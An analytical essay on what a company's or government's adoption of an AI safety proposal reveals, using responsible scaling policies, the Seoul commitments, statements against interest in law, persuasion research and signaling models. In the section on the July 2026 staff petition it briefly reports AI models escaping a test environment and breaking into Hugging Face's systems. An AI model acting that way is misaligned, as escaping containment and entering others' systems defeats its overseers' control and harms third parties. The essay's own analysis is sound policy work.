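# Who adopts an AI safety proposal, and what their adoption shows

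## What an adoption can be evidence of

An AI safety proposal is a plan for lowering the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. It might be a test to run before a model goes on sale, or a rule about when a company must stop training one. Researchers and non-profit groups write many of these plans but have no power to put them into effect, so a company or government usually has to adopt them. When that happens, supporters tend to cite the adoption in the plan's favour, arguing that it must have merit if the companies themselves have signed.

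The strength of that inference depends a lot on who signed and what they gave up by signing. Most of the companies here are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models of their time. They know more about their models than almost any outsider does. But the proposals would also restrict these companies, and they would sometimes profit from them, so their approval mixes expert opinion with self-interest, and it is hard to tell how much of each.

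Since 2023 these developers have made voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. The most elaborate are frontier safety frameworks, policies that developers write for themselves on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The frameworks are a useful test case because the idea went from a small research group to a company and then into law in about two years.

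### From a research group to the statute book

In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous flaws, and to protect the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) pointed out that the text did not specify how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still comply with the wording of the commitments.

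ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities, was already working on an answer, which it called a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. "Scaling" here means making models more capable. Much of the thinking came from the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous. A good RSP would also set out how the developer will test for warning signs, what it will do when they appear, and how outsiders can check.

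One of METR's examples was a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for biological weapons. Its developer would have to be able to stop users from getting that help and thieves from taking the weights. If it could not keep users from getting the help, it would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

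Anthropic adopted the idea first, on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own page. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described the commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". It was reasonable for ARC Evals to help write the policy, but this means that the first adoption was not an independent judgement of the idea.

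The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its then-current models at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to operate on their own. The company committed to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards for their level, a promise it dropped in February 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. In the announcement, Anthropic also assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of its model Claude or disrupt its products. Both statements could be true because most of the burden would come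 later.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the terms, given in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework and say which severe risks it would regard as intolerable without safeguards. In the extreme case it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had signed and twelve had published a framework. By then California law also required large developers to write, publish and follow one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this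 law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

### Five claims that people run together

*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes a common path for safety standards. A company writes an internal policy, a group of companies makes a joint pledge, the practice becomes industry custom, and lawmakers write it into law if too few companies follow it or it falls short. Aviation followed this path. Wildeford argues that it is hard to regulate a technology in advance, and that a practice companies have already tried gives lawmakers some evidence that a rule "will be workable and won't backfire".

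That is a claim about workability. People who cite an adoption often want more from it, and there are at least five things they might want:

1. The risk is real. The harm that the proposal addresses could happen, and is probable or severe enough to bother about.
2. The measure works. Carrying it out would make the harm less probable or less severe.
3. The measure is feasible. A developer can carry it out at a cost it can bear.
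4. The adopter believes in it. The company or government acted because it thought the proposal right, and would stand by it under some pressure.
5. The research behind it was sound. Good evidence and careful reasoning led to the proposal, which is a separate matter from whether the proposal happens to be correct.

METR designed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and to people who think it is too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops where they find dangerous capabilities and continues where they don't, so both camps can accept the policy. This is a sensible way to get agreement, but it means that a company's adoption of an RSP is little evidence about the risk. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary can also adopt one, expecting that it will never have to stop.

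Adoption is not much better evidence for the fifth claim. METR warned in 2023 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Developers adopted frameworks anyway. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Developers adopted the frameworks before the science they relied on was established, so their adoption is hardly evidence that the science is sound.

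METR had hopes for the fourth claim, writing that adopting an RSP should ideally be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice when scaling had become too dangerous and would react properly. This is a claim about the developer's conduct, and a company might be sincere about a policy that does not work.

### A safeguard that is feasible and may or may not work

The second and third claims are easiest to tell apart, as in the case of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. The deployment side of that standard deals mainly with people who have limited resources and expertise and want help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model writes back, and block material of concern. It switched the safeguards on for the relevant models in May 2025. In 2026 it reported that the standard "did prove feasible"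 and that it had met the standard alone, with a reasonable burden on its operations.

If all of that is right, anyone who doubted that a company could run such filters across a commercial product without wrecking the business should give up that doubt, at least for safeguards of this grade. But the fact that the filters are running is not evidence that they stop capable attackers, because a filter that a skilled attacker can get around runs just as smoothly and costs about as much as one that works. Finding out whether they do requires people to try to break the filters and count how often they succeed.

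The adoption also didn't settle whether the models were dangerous enough to need filters. Anthropic put the safeguards in place as a precaution. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't confidently claim that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

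Even the evidence of feasibility extends only to ASL-3. Anthropic cautioned that one company alone might find higher levels impossible to reach, and cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the top grade of security for model weights is "currently not possible". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, rates the effectiveness of frameworks in general as uncertain. Outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard external audit exists.

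Adoption is direct evidence that a proposal is feasible, because doing something shows that it can be done. It supports other claims about the proposal only if it shows that the adopter believes them and the adopter is in a position to know. For example, Anthropic may well have private test results on its classifiers, and its willingness to keep paying for them may reflect those results. If so, the adoption is some evidence that the classifiers work. But this evidence is weaker, because companies do things for reasons other than belief, and their beliefs can be wrong.

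### Who adopts

Whether an adoption reveals a belief depends on what the adopter stands to gain or lose. It helps to sort adopters by stake.

A bound party is an actor whose own conduct the proposal would restrict, typically a developer that agrees to hold back its own models. An enforcing party, such as a regulator, bears little of the cost of compliance. It gains authority from a new rule and may have to answer for it if the rule fails. A beneficiary would gain power, money or security from the adoption, such as a firm that sells safety audits or a developer that already meets a standard its competitors would have to spend heavily to reach. A hostile party is a rival or critic who had reasons to want the proposal to fail.

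Real adopters seldom fit only one of these categories. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting", which makes it a bound party, and in the same passage said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. If they did, a company that had moved early might have a head start on compliance. It might also simply think the policies are a good idea. Either motive would produce the same document, so outsiders can't tell from reading it which one was at work. The passage opens by welcoming the British government's support for the approach. That government went on to co-host the Seoul summit and announce the resulting pledge as a world first, so it too had an interest in the pledge apart from its merits.

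METR was involved in even more ways. It proposed the idea and advised the first adopter, and its founder, Beth Barnes, supplied a favourable quotation for the Seoul press release. People also move between roles. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, when he praised the Seoul commitments. By the time *Trust but Verify*, which he co-wrote, came out in November 2026, he had gone to work at Anthropic, and another of its writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services. A list of endorsers can therefore contain fewer separate points of view than it seems to, though none of this makes anyone's judgement wrong.

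### What they adopt, and how firmly

"Adopted" covers a wide range of acts, which run roughly from light to heavy.

Endorsement is the lightest form of adoption. The Seoul press release carries about two dozen approving quotations from ministers, executives and researchers, each only a paragraph long. A pledge is stronger evidence, because others can hold a company to the text it signed. The Seoul pledge also had a deadline, with thresholds due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A written policy goes further and states what the particular company will do at which point. By the end of 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul pledge and twelve had produced a policy, so several had gone no further than the pledge.

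Practice comes after the written policy, when the company spends the money or holds back the product, as Anthropic did when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. Law comes last, and it binds companies that never volunteered.

A developer that adopts a policy it wrote and can rewrite has restricted itself less than the wording suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the document, though readers could easily think it had bound itself permanently.

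The order also measures how firmly an act commits somebody, which differs from how much evidence the act provides. When a proposal becomes law, the adopters are the legislators who vote for it, and they do not have to comply with a rule on frontier developers. A statute can therefore bind developers strictly but be weaker evidence of its adopters' willingness to bear the cost than a modest safeguard that a company pays for itself.

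Companies can also adopt part of a proposal and take credit for the whole. METR's 2023 outline centred on a readiness to stop making models more capable. When METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, all twelve described safeguards for deployed models, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The twelve companies that had adopted safety frameworks therefore included four that left out conditions for halting development.

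### The likelihood ratio

All this can be summarized in one number, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an adoption if the idea is good divided by its probability if the idea is bad. A ratio of 1 means the adoption is equally probable either way, so it is not evidence for or against the idea. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the adoption should raise confidence that the idea is good. "Good" has to refer to one of the five claims at a time, and from here on it means that the measure works.

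In a hypothetical set of 200 proposals, 100 work and 100 do not, so before any news arrives, a given proposal has a 50% chance of working. This example can be used to compare three kinds of adoption.

The first is a pledge that is easy to sign. Companies sign 60 of the 100 good proposals, but because signing is so easy, they also sign 50 of the bad ones. About 55% of the signed proposals (60 of 110) are good, so the pledge barely changes the estimated chance that a proposal is good.

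The second is a regulator's rule. The regulator adopts 50 of the good proposals and 25 of the bad ones, so 50 of its 75 rules, or 67%, are good.

The third is a restriction that a developer imposes on itself and cannot easily escape. Developers hate these restrictions, so they accept only 20 of the good proposals and 4 of the bad ones. This is the rarest of the three acts, but it is by some way the most informative, because 83% of the accepted proposals are good.

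The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Developers turn down 80 of the good self-restrictions and 96 of the bad ones, so 80 of the 176 refusals, or about 45%, concern good proposals. A refusal lowers the estimated chance that a proposal is good by only about five points, because developers would probably refuse it whether it was good or bad.

| Form of adoption | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after adoption | Estimate after refusal |
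|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pledge | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 44% |
| Regulator's rule | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| Binding self-restriction | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 | 83% | 45% |

These numbers are invented. They illustrate the reasoning and measure nothing about any real company or regulator.

On these figures, a developer's refusal to bind itself is very weak evidence that a proposal is bad, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. The developer would have turned down four good ideas in five. A regulator's refusal is the strongest evidence against a proposal, because here a regulator adopts half of the good ideas and so is less likely to refuse one.

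Two people can agree on how strong the evidence from an adoption is and still disagree about the proposal afterwards if they started with different probabilities. In general, the odds after the news equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, where odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Even odds times 5 gives 5 to 1, which is the 83% above. Somebody who first gave the proposal a 10% chance starts with odds of 1 to 9, and the same self-restriction raises them to 5 to 9, or about 36%.

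How much each additional adopter adds to the evidence depends on how independently the adopters decided. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul. If each signature carried a ratio of 1.2 and each company had decided on its own, the ratios would multiply to about 18, enough to raise an even chance to 95%. But the companies signed the same text on the same occasion, urged by the same two governments, and a company that sees its competitors signing has a reason to sign whatever it thinks of the idea. If any one signature guaranteed the rest, all sixteen would be worth only as much as one, and the estimate would be 55%. The right estimate for Seoul is somewhere between the two, probably much closer to 55%.

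The same act can also have quite different likelihood ratios for different claims. A company could hardly run the ASL-3 filters for a year if running them were infeasible, so for feasibility the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is very large. For effectiveness, the fact that the filters are running gives a ratio of only about 1, and anything above that has to come from what Anthropic privately knows about them.

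In most disputes over an adoption, people ask whether the company would have signed a good proposal, which it might have. They leave out the harder question of how likely it was to sign a bad one. It might have done so because signing required nothing of it, or because the terms hurt its competitors more than itself. The following sections examine what determines these probabilities in real cases, beginning with the old courtroom rule that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them.

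## Statements against interest

American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts, because the speaker may have lied or misremembered and can't be cross-examined. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements that hurt the speaker. A judge may admit one if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. If the statement is a confession offered in a criminal case, other circumstances must also clearly support it.

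Justice O'Connor (1994), in *Williamson v. United States*, based the exception on the common-sense idea that even people "who are not especially honest" seldom incriminate themselves by saying things they think are false. This reasoning is attractive to anyone judging an AI company, because a developer's agreement to a rule that will cost it money seems informative even to people who distrust the developer.

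Courts use the hearsay exception for statements against interest as a fallback when the person who made the statement can't testify. Likewise, a developer's agreement to a safeguard is evidence to fall back on when nobody can test the safeguard directly.

### Only the parts that hurt

In the *Williamson* case, a deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on a highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot of his rental car. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson and that he was to leave them in a dumpster. When the agent began arranging a fake delivery, Harris took back the dumpster story and said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him, had turned round and had seen the police searching the car. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the agent repeated Harris's account to the court, and Williamson was convicted.

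The Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the lower court to examine the confession remark by remark, because a confession doesn't make the remarks around it more believable. O'Connor wrote that "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine was against his interest, since it gave up his only possible defence to a possession charge. Naming Williamson did Harris little harm and may have helped him, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the major ones.

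Four justices, in an opinion by Justice Ginsburg, went further and would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with enough cocaine for a minimum of twelve years in prison, and a denial was unlikely to save him. Admitting his involvement therefore did him little further harm, and it gave him a chance to blame somebody else. Justice Kennedy and two colleagues would have admitted more of the surrounding story. North Carolina's courts are also less strict. According to the UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest* (2023), they admit harmless remarks that are "integral" to an incriminating one, but they require that the speaker understood the danger when speaking.

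Ginsburg's point also applies to companies. How much an admission hurts a company depends on what would have happened without it, so a developer that expects regulation anyway loses little by asking for it.

### Four premises

A bound party's agreement deserves extra weight only if four conditions all hold. The party must lose something by adopting the proposal, know that it will, have no hidden gain that offsets the loss, and be well informed about the matter.

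The first premise often fails because of timing. The federal rule requires a statement to be against the speaker's interest "when made". A developer that promises to stop work if a future model proves too dangerous loses nothing on the day it promises, and it may never lose anything if it also decides what counts as too dangerous. By contrast, a developer that switches on a safeguard with daily running costs starts losing money immediately.

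The second premise usually holds. Frontier developers have lawyers, and Anthropic's forecast of when its ASL-3 requirements would start to matter proved about right. The premise may be more doubtful for companies that sign a joint pledge at a summit and never write the policy it requires. People can also make an admission they know will hurt them in order to escape pressure. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, finds false confessions in more than a quarter of the American convictions that DNA testing has overturned. Suspects confess partly because the interrogation is happening now and the trial is months away. A company that two governments are urging to sign faces a milder version of the same choice.

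The third premise is the hardest to check because outsiders can't see a company's private calculations. A safety rule might hurt its rivals more, or please customers and officials. Courts have the same difficulty with confessions. In a note on the latest amendment to the evidence rule on statements against interest, the drafting committee tells judges to consider the speaker's likely motives and any outside evidence for or against the statement. Some courts had been refusing to look at the outside evidence.

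The fourth premise is about knowledge, which a developer can lack however much it sacrifices. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) studied how people judge a used car's worth from other people's estimates. They distinguished a source's bias, the direction in which its reports tend to miss the truth, from its expertise, how closely its reports track the truth. Speaking against interest is a reason to worry less about bias, but it doesn't show expertise. A developer may sincerely accept an expensive and useless safeguard because it misunderstands the threat. Developers know a lot about what their models can do and what a safeguard costs to run. They know less about how a terrorist would use a model, and probably less still about whether a treaty would hold.

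### A framework read clause by clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and its announcement contain several statements, which the *Williamson* method would take one at a time.

| Statement in 2023 | Effect on Anthropic when made | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Its current models belong at ASL-2 | Helpful: the heavier safeguards can wait | None |
| Current uses of Claude will not change | Helpful: reassures customers | None |
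| All frontier developers should adopt such policies | Helpful or neutral: the burden falls on others | None |
| ASL-3 will bring "difficult, binding constraints" | Somewhat harmful: warns investors of later costs | Some |
| It will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Harmful if it ever applies, but Anthropic judges when it applies and can rewrite it | A little |

People who cite the policy as a sacrifice usually mean the promise to pause, in the last row, which looks like the most damaging thing in the document. But it is a promise rather than a report of fact, and Anthropic could withdraw it, as it later did. The call for others to adopt such policies is like Harris naming Williamson. It may be entirely right, but the commitments next to it don't make it more credible.

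On Ginsburg's reasoning, Anthropic's 2026 admission that its capability thresholds were ambiguous gets no extra credit as a statement against interest. The company conceded that a central part of its own safety policy didn't work as planned, but the admission accompanied and helped to justify a revision that dropped the promise to pause. METR's own warning about capability tests is still a good reason to believe the admission, because METR gave it in 2023, while it was promoting the policies that depended on those tests. The committee wants judges to look at this kind of outside evidence.

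### The criterion of embarrassment

Historians of early Christianity use a similar argument. John Meier set it out in the first volume of *A Marginal Jew* (1991) as the criterion of embarrassment, which holds that the early Church is unlikely to have invented a story that would have embarrassed it. The usual example is the baptism of Jesus by John the Baptist. Baptism was for the forgiveness of sins, and performing it seemed to make John superior to Jesus. Mark tells the story plainly, but Matthew has John object first and the fourth Gospel leaves the baptism out, so the event was awkward for these writers and presumably not their invention.

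Meier cautioned that modern readers can be wrong about what embarrassed ancient ones. The cry from the cross, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?", sounds like despair, but it is the opening of a psalm, and early Christians could have added it as scripture. Rafael Rodríguez went further in an essay in *Jesus, Criteria, and the Demise of Authenticity* (2012). He argued that the Gospel writers chose what to include, so they presumably had some use for any story they kept, and calling one an embarrassment assumes more about their thinking than anyone knows.

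Both objections apply to AI companies. When a developer warns that its next model might help somebody build a biological weapon, an outsider may see a painful admission, but an investor may take it as a sign that the model is extremely capable. A company's staff also edit its policies before publishing them, so they have accepted any awkward passage that remains. A leaked internal memo would be better evidence than the same words in a press release.

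### What persuades people

Psychologists have found that audiences give speakers credit for arguing against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read one of two interviews with a career criminal, who argued that the courts should have either less power or more. Other readers got the same opinions from a respected public official. The criminal did not persuade readers when he argued for weaker courts, and their opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

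Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied why this happens in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Participants read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The researchers described the candidate as having either a business or an environmentalist background, and the audience as friendly to either the company or the environmental cause. Readers changed their minds more when the speech went against what they expected of the speaker. They attributed the speech to the facts about the river because they had no other explanation for it.

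The two versions of the experiment correspond to two kinds of bias. A speaker with reporting bias knows the truth but slants it to please the audience. A speaker with knowledge bias is sincere, but their background has exposed them to only one side of the story. Speaking against interest is good evidence that reporting bias is absent. It is much weaker evidence that knowledge bias is absent, because people can give up a great deal of money for a belief they picked up from their friends.

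None of these experiments shows that audiences are right to be persuaded. Walster and colleagues measured opinions about courts, and there was no correct answer to compare those opinions with. People can also exploit the effect. Lawyers and publicists use a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder, in which they reveal something bad about themselves before an opponent does. Kotowski, who studied the tactic, described earlier findings on whether it works as inconsistent, but speakers who use it are trying to get credit for candour while choosing how much damage to accept.

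Audiences seem to rely most on who is speaking when they are paying the least attention. In the first experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), some students expected to discuss the topic later and others did not. Those who expected a discussion were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to them. The other students responded to likeability instead. A busy legislator who hears that even the AI companies want a rule is probably closer to the second group.

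### Why a reluctant adviser can be the best one

Political economists have worked out when an audience should be persuaded. Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) models a decision-maker who relies on a better-informed adviser with its own preferences. The adviser sees some evidence and recommends for or against. Its bias affects how much evidence it needs to make a given recommendation.

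Suppose an adviser studies 100 safety measures that work and 100 that don't, and finds the following evidence.

| Evidence the adviser sees | Measures that work | Measures that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 10 |
| Middling | 35 | 35 |
| Weak | 15 | 55 |

Suppose two advisers see the same evidence on 200 safety measures, half of which work. One dislikes safety measures and endorses them only when the evidence is strong. This reluctant adviser endorses 50 that work and 10 that don't, a likelihood ratio of 5. The other is keen and also endorses the middling cases, for a total of 85 that work and 45 that don't, a ratio of about 1.9. The keen adviser's refusals are more informative, however. They lower the chance that a measure works from 50% to 21%, compared with 36% for a refusal from the reluctant adviser.

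Calvert's more surprising result is that a decision-maker may do best with an adviser who shares their prejudice. Suppose a sceptical legislator gives a measure a 25% chance of working and will vote for it only above 50%. The keen adviser's endorsement raises the estimate to 39%, so the legislator votes no whatever that adviser recommends. The reluctant adviser's endorsement raises it to about 63%, which changes the vote.

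All of this depends on the adviser having seen real evidence. If strong, middling and weak results were each as likely for a bad measure as for a good one, both advisers' endorsements would have a ratio of 1, however reluctant one of them was to endorse.

Voters appear to reason roughly as they should under Calvert's model. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight, in *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), used surveys from the American presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2004 to compare newspaper readers interviewed before and after their paper endorsed a candidate. An endorsement of a Democrat moved more readers when it came from a neutral or right-leaning paper than when it came from a left-leaning one. They estimate that the least predictable endorsements changed the minds of only about 3% of a paper's readers, and the most predictable ones fewer than 1%.

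Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi applied the idea to leaders in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). Voters often can't tell whether a leader has chosen a policy because circumstances require it or because the leader always wanted it. When Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, opened relations with China in 1972, ideology was an unlikely explanation, so voters could infer that the policy made sense. A dove would have had more trouble convincing them. In the model, this can make a drastic policy more likely to come from a leader who would ordinarily oppose it.

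How much an AI company's support for a safety rule shows depends on the company. Anthropic's founders have warned about AI risk for years, so its support is closer to a left-leaning newspaper endorsing a Democrat than to a statement against interest, even though regulation would restrict it along with every other developer. The same support from a company that usually fights such rules would be stronger evidence, provided it had no commercial reason to change its position.

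### The July 2026 staff petition

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that do AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that progress would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed "to deliberately pace" this research. An early copy carried 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

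These people signed as individuals, and many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Many readers saw their signatures as a textbook statement against interest. Congressman Gottheimer (2026) cited "the serious warnings from the people building them" in a press release the following week, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*.

The shares matter less than they seem to, because they would hardly deter most employees from signing a petition they only half believe. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee holds $5 million of stock, a slowdown would cut its value by a fifth, and the petition makes a slowdown one percentage point more likely. The petition then costs that employee $10,000 in expectation. But one signature among a thousand supplies perhaps a thousandth of the effect, so signing costs about $10. The sum would be much larger for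 a founder with billions at stake and a famous name.

Signing also carried little risk at work, at least in some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees who sign a text that management helped write are hardly defying their employer, and in some teams it may have been more awkward not to sign.

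The signers did not ask for a slowdown now, either. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers...*, that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. Critics also suspected a hidden gain, since rules on the pace of research could protect the companies already in front.

The *Williamson* method is useful here too. The warning about losing control is against the signers' interest, because they are building the systems and admitting that their work could become dangerous. They also say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That may well be true, but it is also an excuse that shifts responsibility to their rivals and the government. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists "You could just stop" as the most common theme among hostile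 replies. The warning doesn't make the excuse more credible, so anyone who wants to know whether competition prevents a company from slowing down alone should look for other evidence.

The signers use unreleased models every day and can see how much of the research those models already do, so few people are better placed to judge whether AI research is close to being automated. They have no such advantage in judging whether governments could agree on a pace and verify it, and they concede in the petition that the tools don't exist yet. The petition is therefore mainly evidence that the risk is real, and only slight evidence that the remedy would work.

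Even the signers' worry about the risk came partly from information that was already public. A week before the petition, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Daily Brief called this almost certainly the main catalyst for the petition. Readers who were already more worried because of the break-in would be counting it twice if they treated a thousand engineers' reaction to it as new evidence.

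Anthropic's employees signed the letter at a higher rate than OpenAI's or Google's. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a favourable commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced a count by Andrew Trask that compared the number of signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. At Anthropic, 546 of 5,567 people had signed, or 9.8%, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The likelier explanation for much of the gap is that Anthropic attracts people who were already worried about AI and who then spend their days with colleagues who agree, though its staff may also see more alarming things than Google's do.

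This is the knowledge bias of the river experiment. The signers defied the expectation that employees will say what suits their employer's profits, but many of them had gone into AI safety and so were already expected to think AI is dangerous. One signer at DeepMind wrote of having dedicated a career to the problem. Amodei had already signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so his signature on a milder text in 2026 adds little evidence. The 96% who didn't sign are weak evidence the other way, since the headcounts include staff far from research and nobody knows how many of them saw the petition before it came out.

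A signature is stronger evidence when the signer has opposed earlier safety proposals. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, argued against California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. He signed this text, and said that he did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow down, only that it would be negligent to have no plan. His colleague Leo Gao also signed, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Mowshowitz thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous, so that people with different views of the danger could all sign. If so, the number of signatures supports only the weakest view that any signer held, which is roughly Ball's.

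Signers' individual comments are more revealing than the joint text. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved, which puts some of the burden on companies like his own. Geoff Penington, a researcher at OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder to find. The remark is minor, but Penington is in a position to know, and it is hard to see what there was to gain from making it.

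## What a commitment must cost to show sincerity

An employee who half believed the July petition could sign it as easily as one who believed all of it. Economists call a statement like that cheap talk, because it is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be useful between people who want the same thing. A driver who indicates left, for example, has no reason to deceive the driver behind. It is much less useful from a company that gains customers or lenient regulation by sounding careful, since a careless company can use the same words.

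Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains what would make such a claim believable. Employers in his model can't tell which applicants are able, and every applicant claims to be. But studying is harder for the less able, so a long enough course takes more effort than the better job is worth to them. Only the able enrol, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

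Safety promises can work the same way. Suppose looking safe is worth 10 to any developer, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. A sincere developer would do much of the promised work anyway, so keeping the promise costs it only 6. An insincere developer would otherwise skip that work, so keeping the promise costs it 15. The sincere developer would gain 4 by promising and the insincere one would lose 5, so only the sincere one promises. Economists say the signal separates the two types.

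The insincere developer would make the promise if its lawyers found a loophole that let it comply only on paper, cutting its cost from 15 to 4. It would also do so if the reward rose to 20, perhaps because a government started buying only from developers that look safe.

| Situation | Sincere developer's net gain | Insincere developer's net gain | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 10, costs 6 and 15 | +4 | −5 | Sincere only |
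| Loophole cuts the insincere cost to 4 | +4 | +6 | Both |
| Reward rises to 20 | +14 | +5 | Both |
| Reward falls to 5 | −1 | −10 | Neither |

When both the sincere and the insincere developer adopt, the likelihood ratio for sincerity is 1, so adoption is no evidence of sincerity. The loophole is the worse of the two failures because it lets the insincere developer gain more from adopting than the sincere one does. If adopting also carried a fee of 5, only the insincere developer would still adopt. In the last row neither developer adopts, so outsiders learn nothing from a refusal.

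A commitment separates companies that believe in a safety measure from those that don't only if the reward is greater than the cost to the believers and less than the cost to the others. The size of the sacrifice matters less than people tend to assume. If a promise cost both kinds of company 9 and the reward were higher, both would make it. Anyone who cites how much a company gave up as evidence of sincerity also needs to estimate how much a company that didn't believe in the measure would have given up by doing the same thing.

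Most real signals fall between separating (only sincere developers adopt) and empty (sincere and insincere developers adopt at the same rate). Suppose all of 100 sincere developers adopt a commitment, and 30 of 100 insincere ones also adopt it because they have found a loophole. Sincere developers are then about 3.3 times as likely to adopt, so learning that a developer has adopted raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 77%.

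A document can also become a weaker signal when it is easier to write. Job applications and start-up pitches are informative partly because good ones take knowledge and effort. In experiments with employers and investors, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found that giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate at telling strong candidates from weak ones, though accuracy improved in some settings. Similarly, a company with a dozen published safety frameworks to copy can produce a respectable one without much thought.

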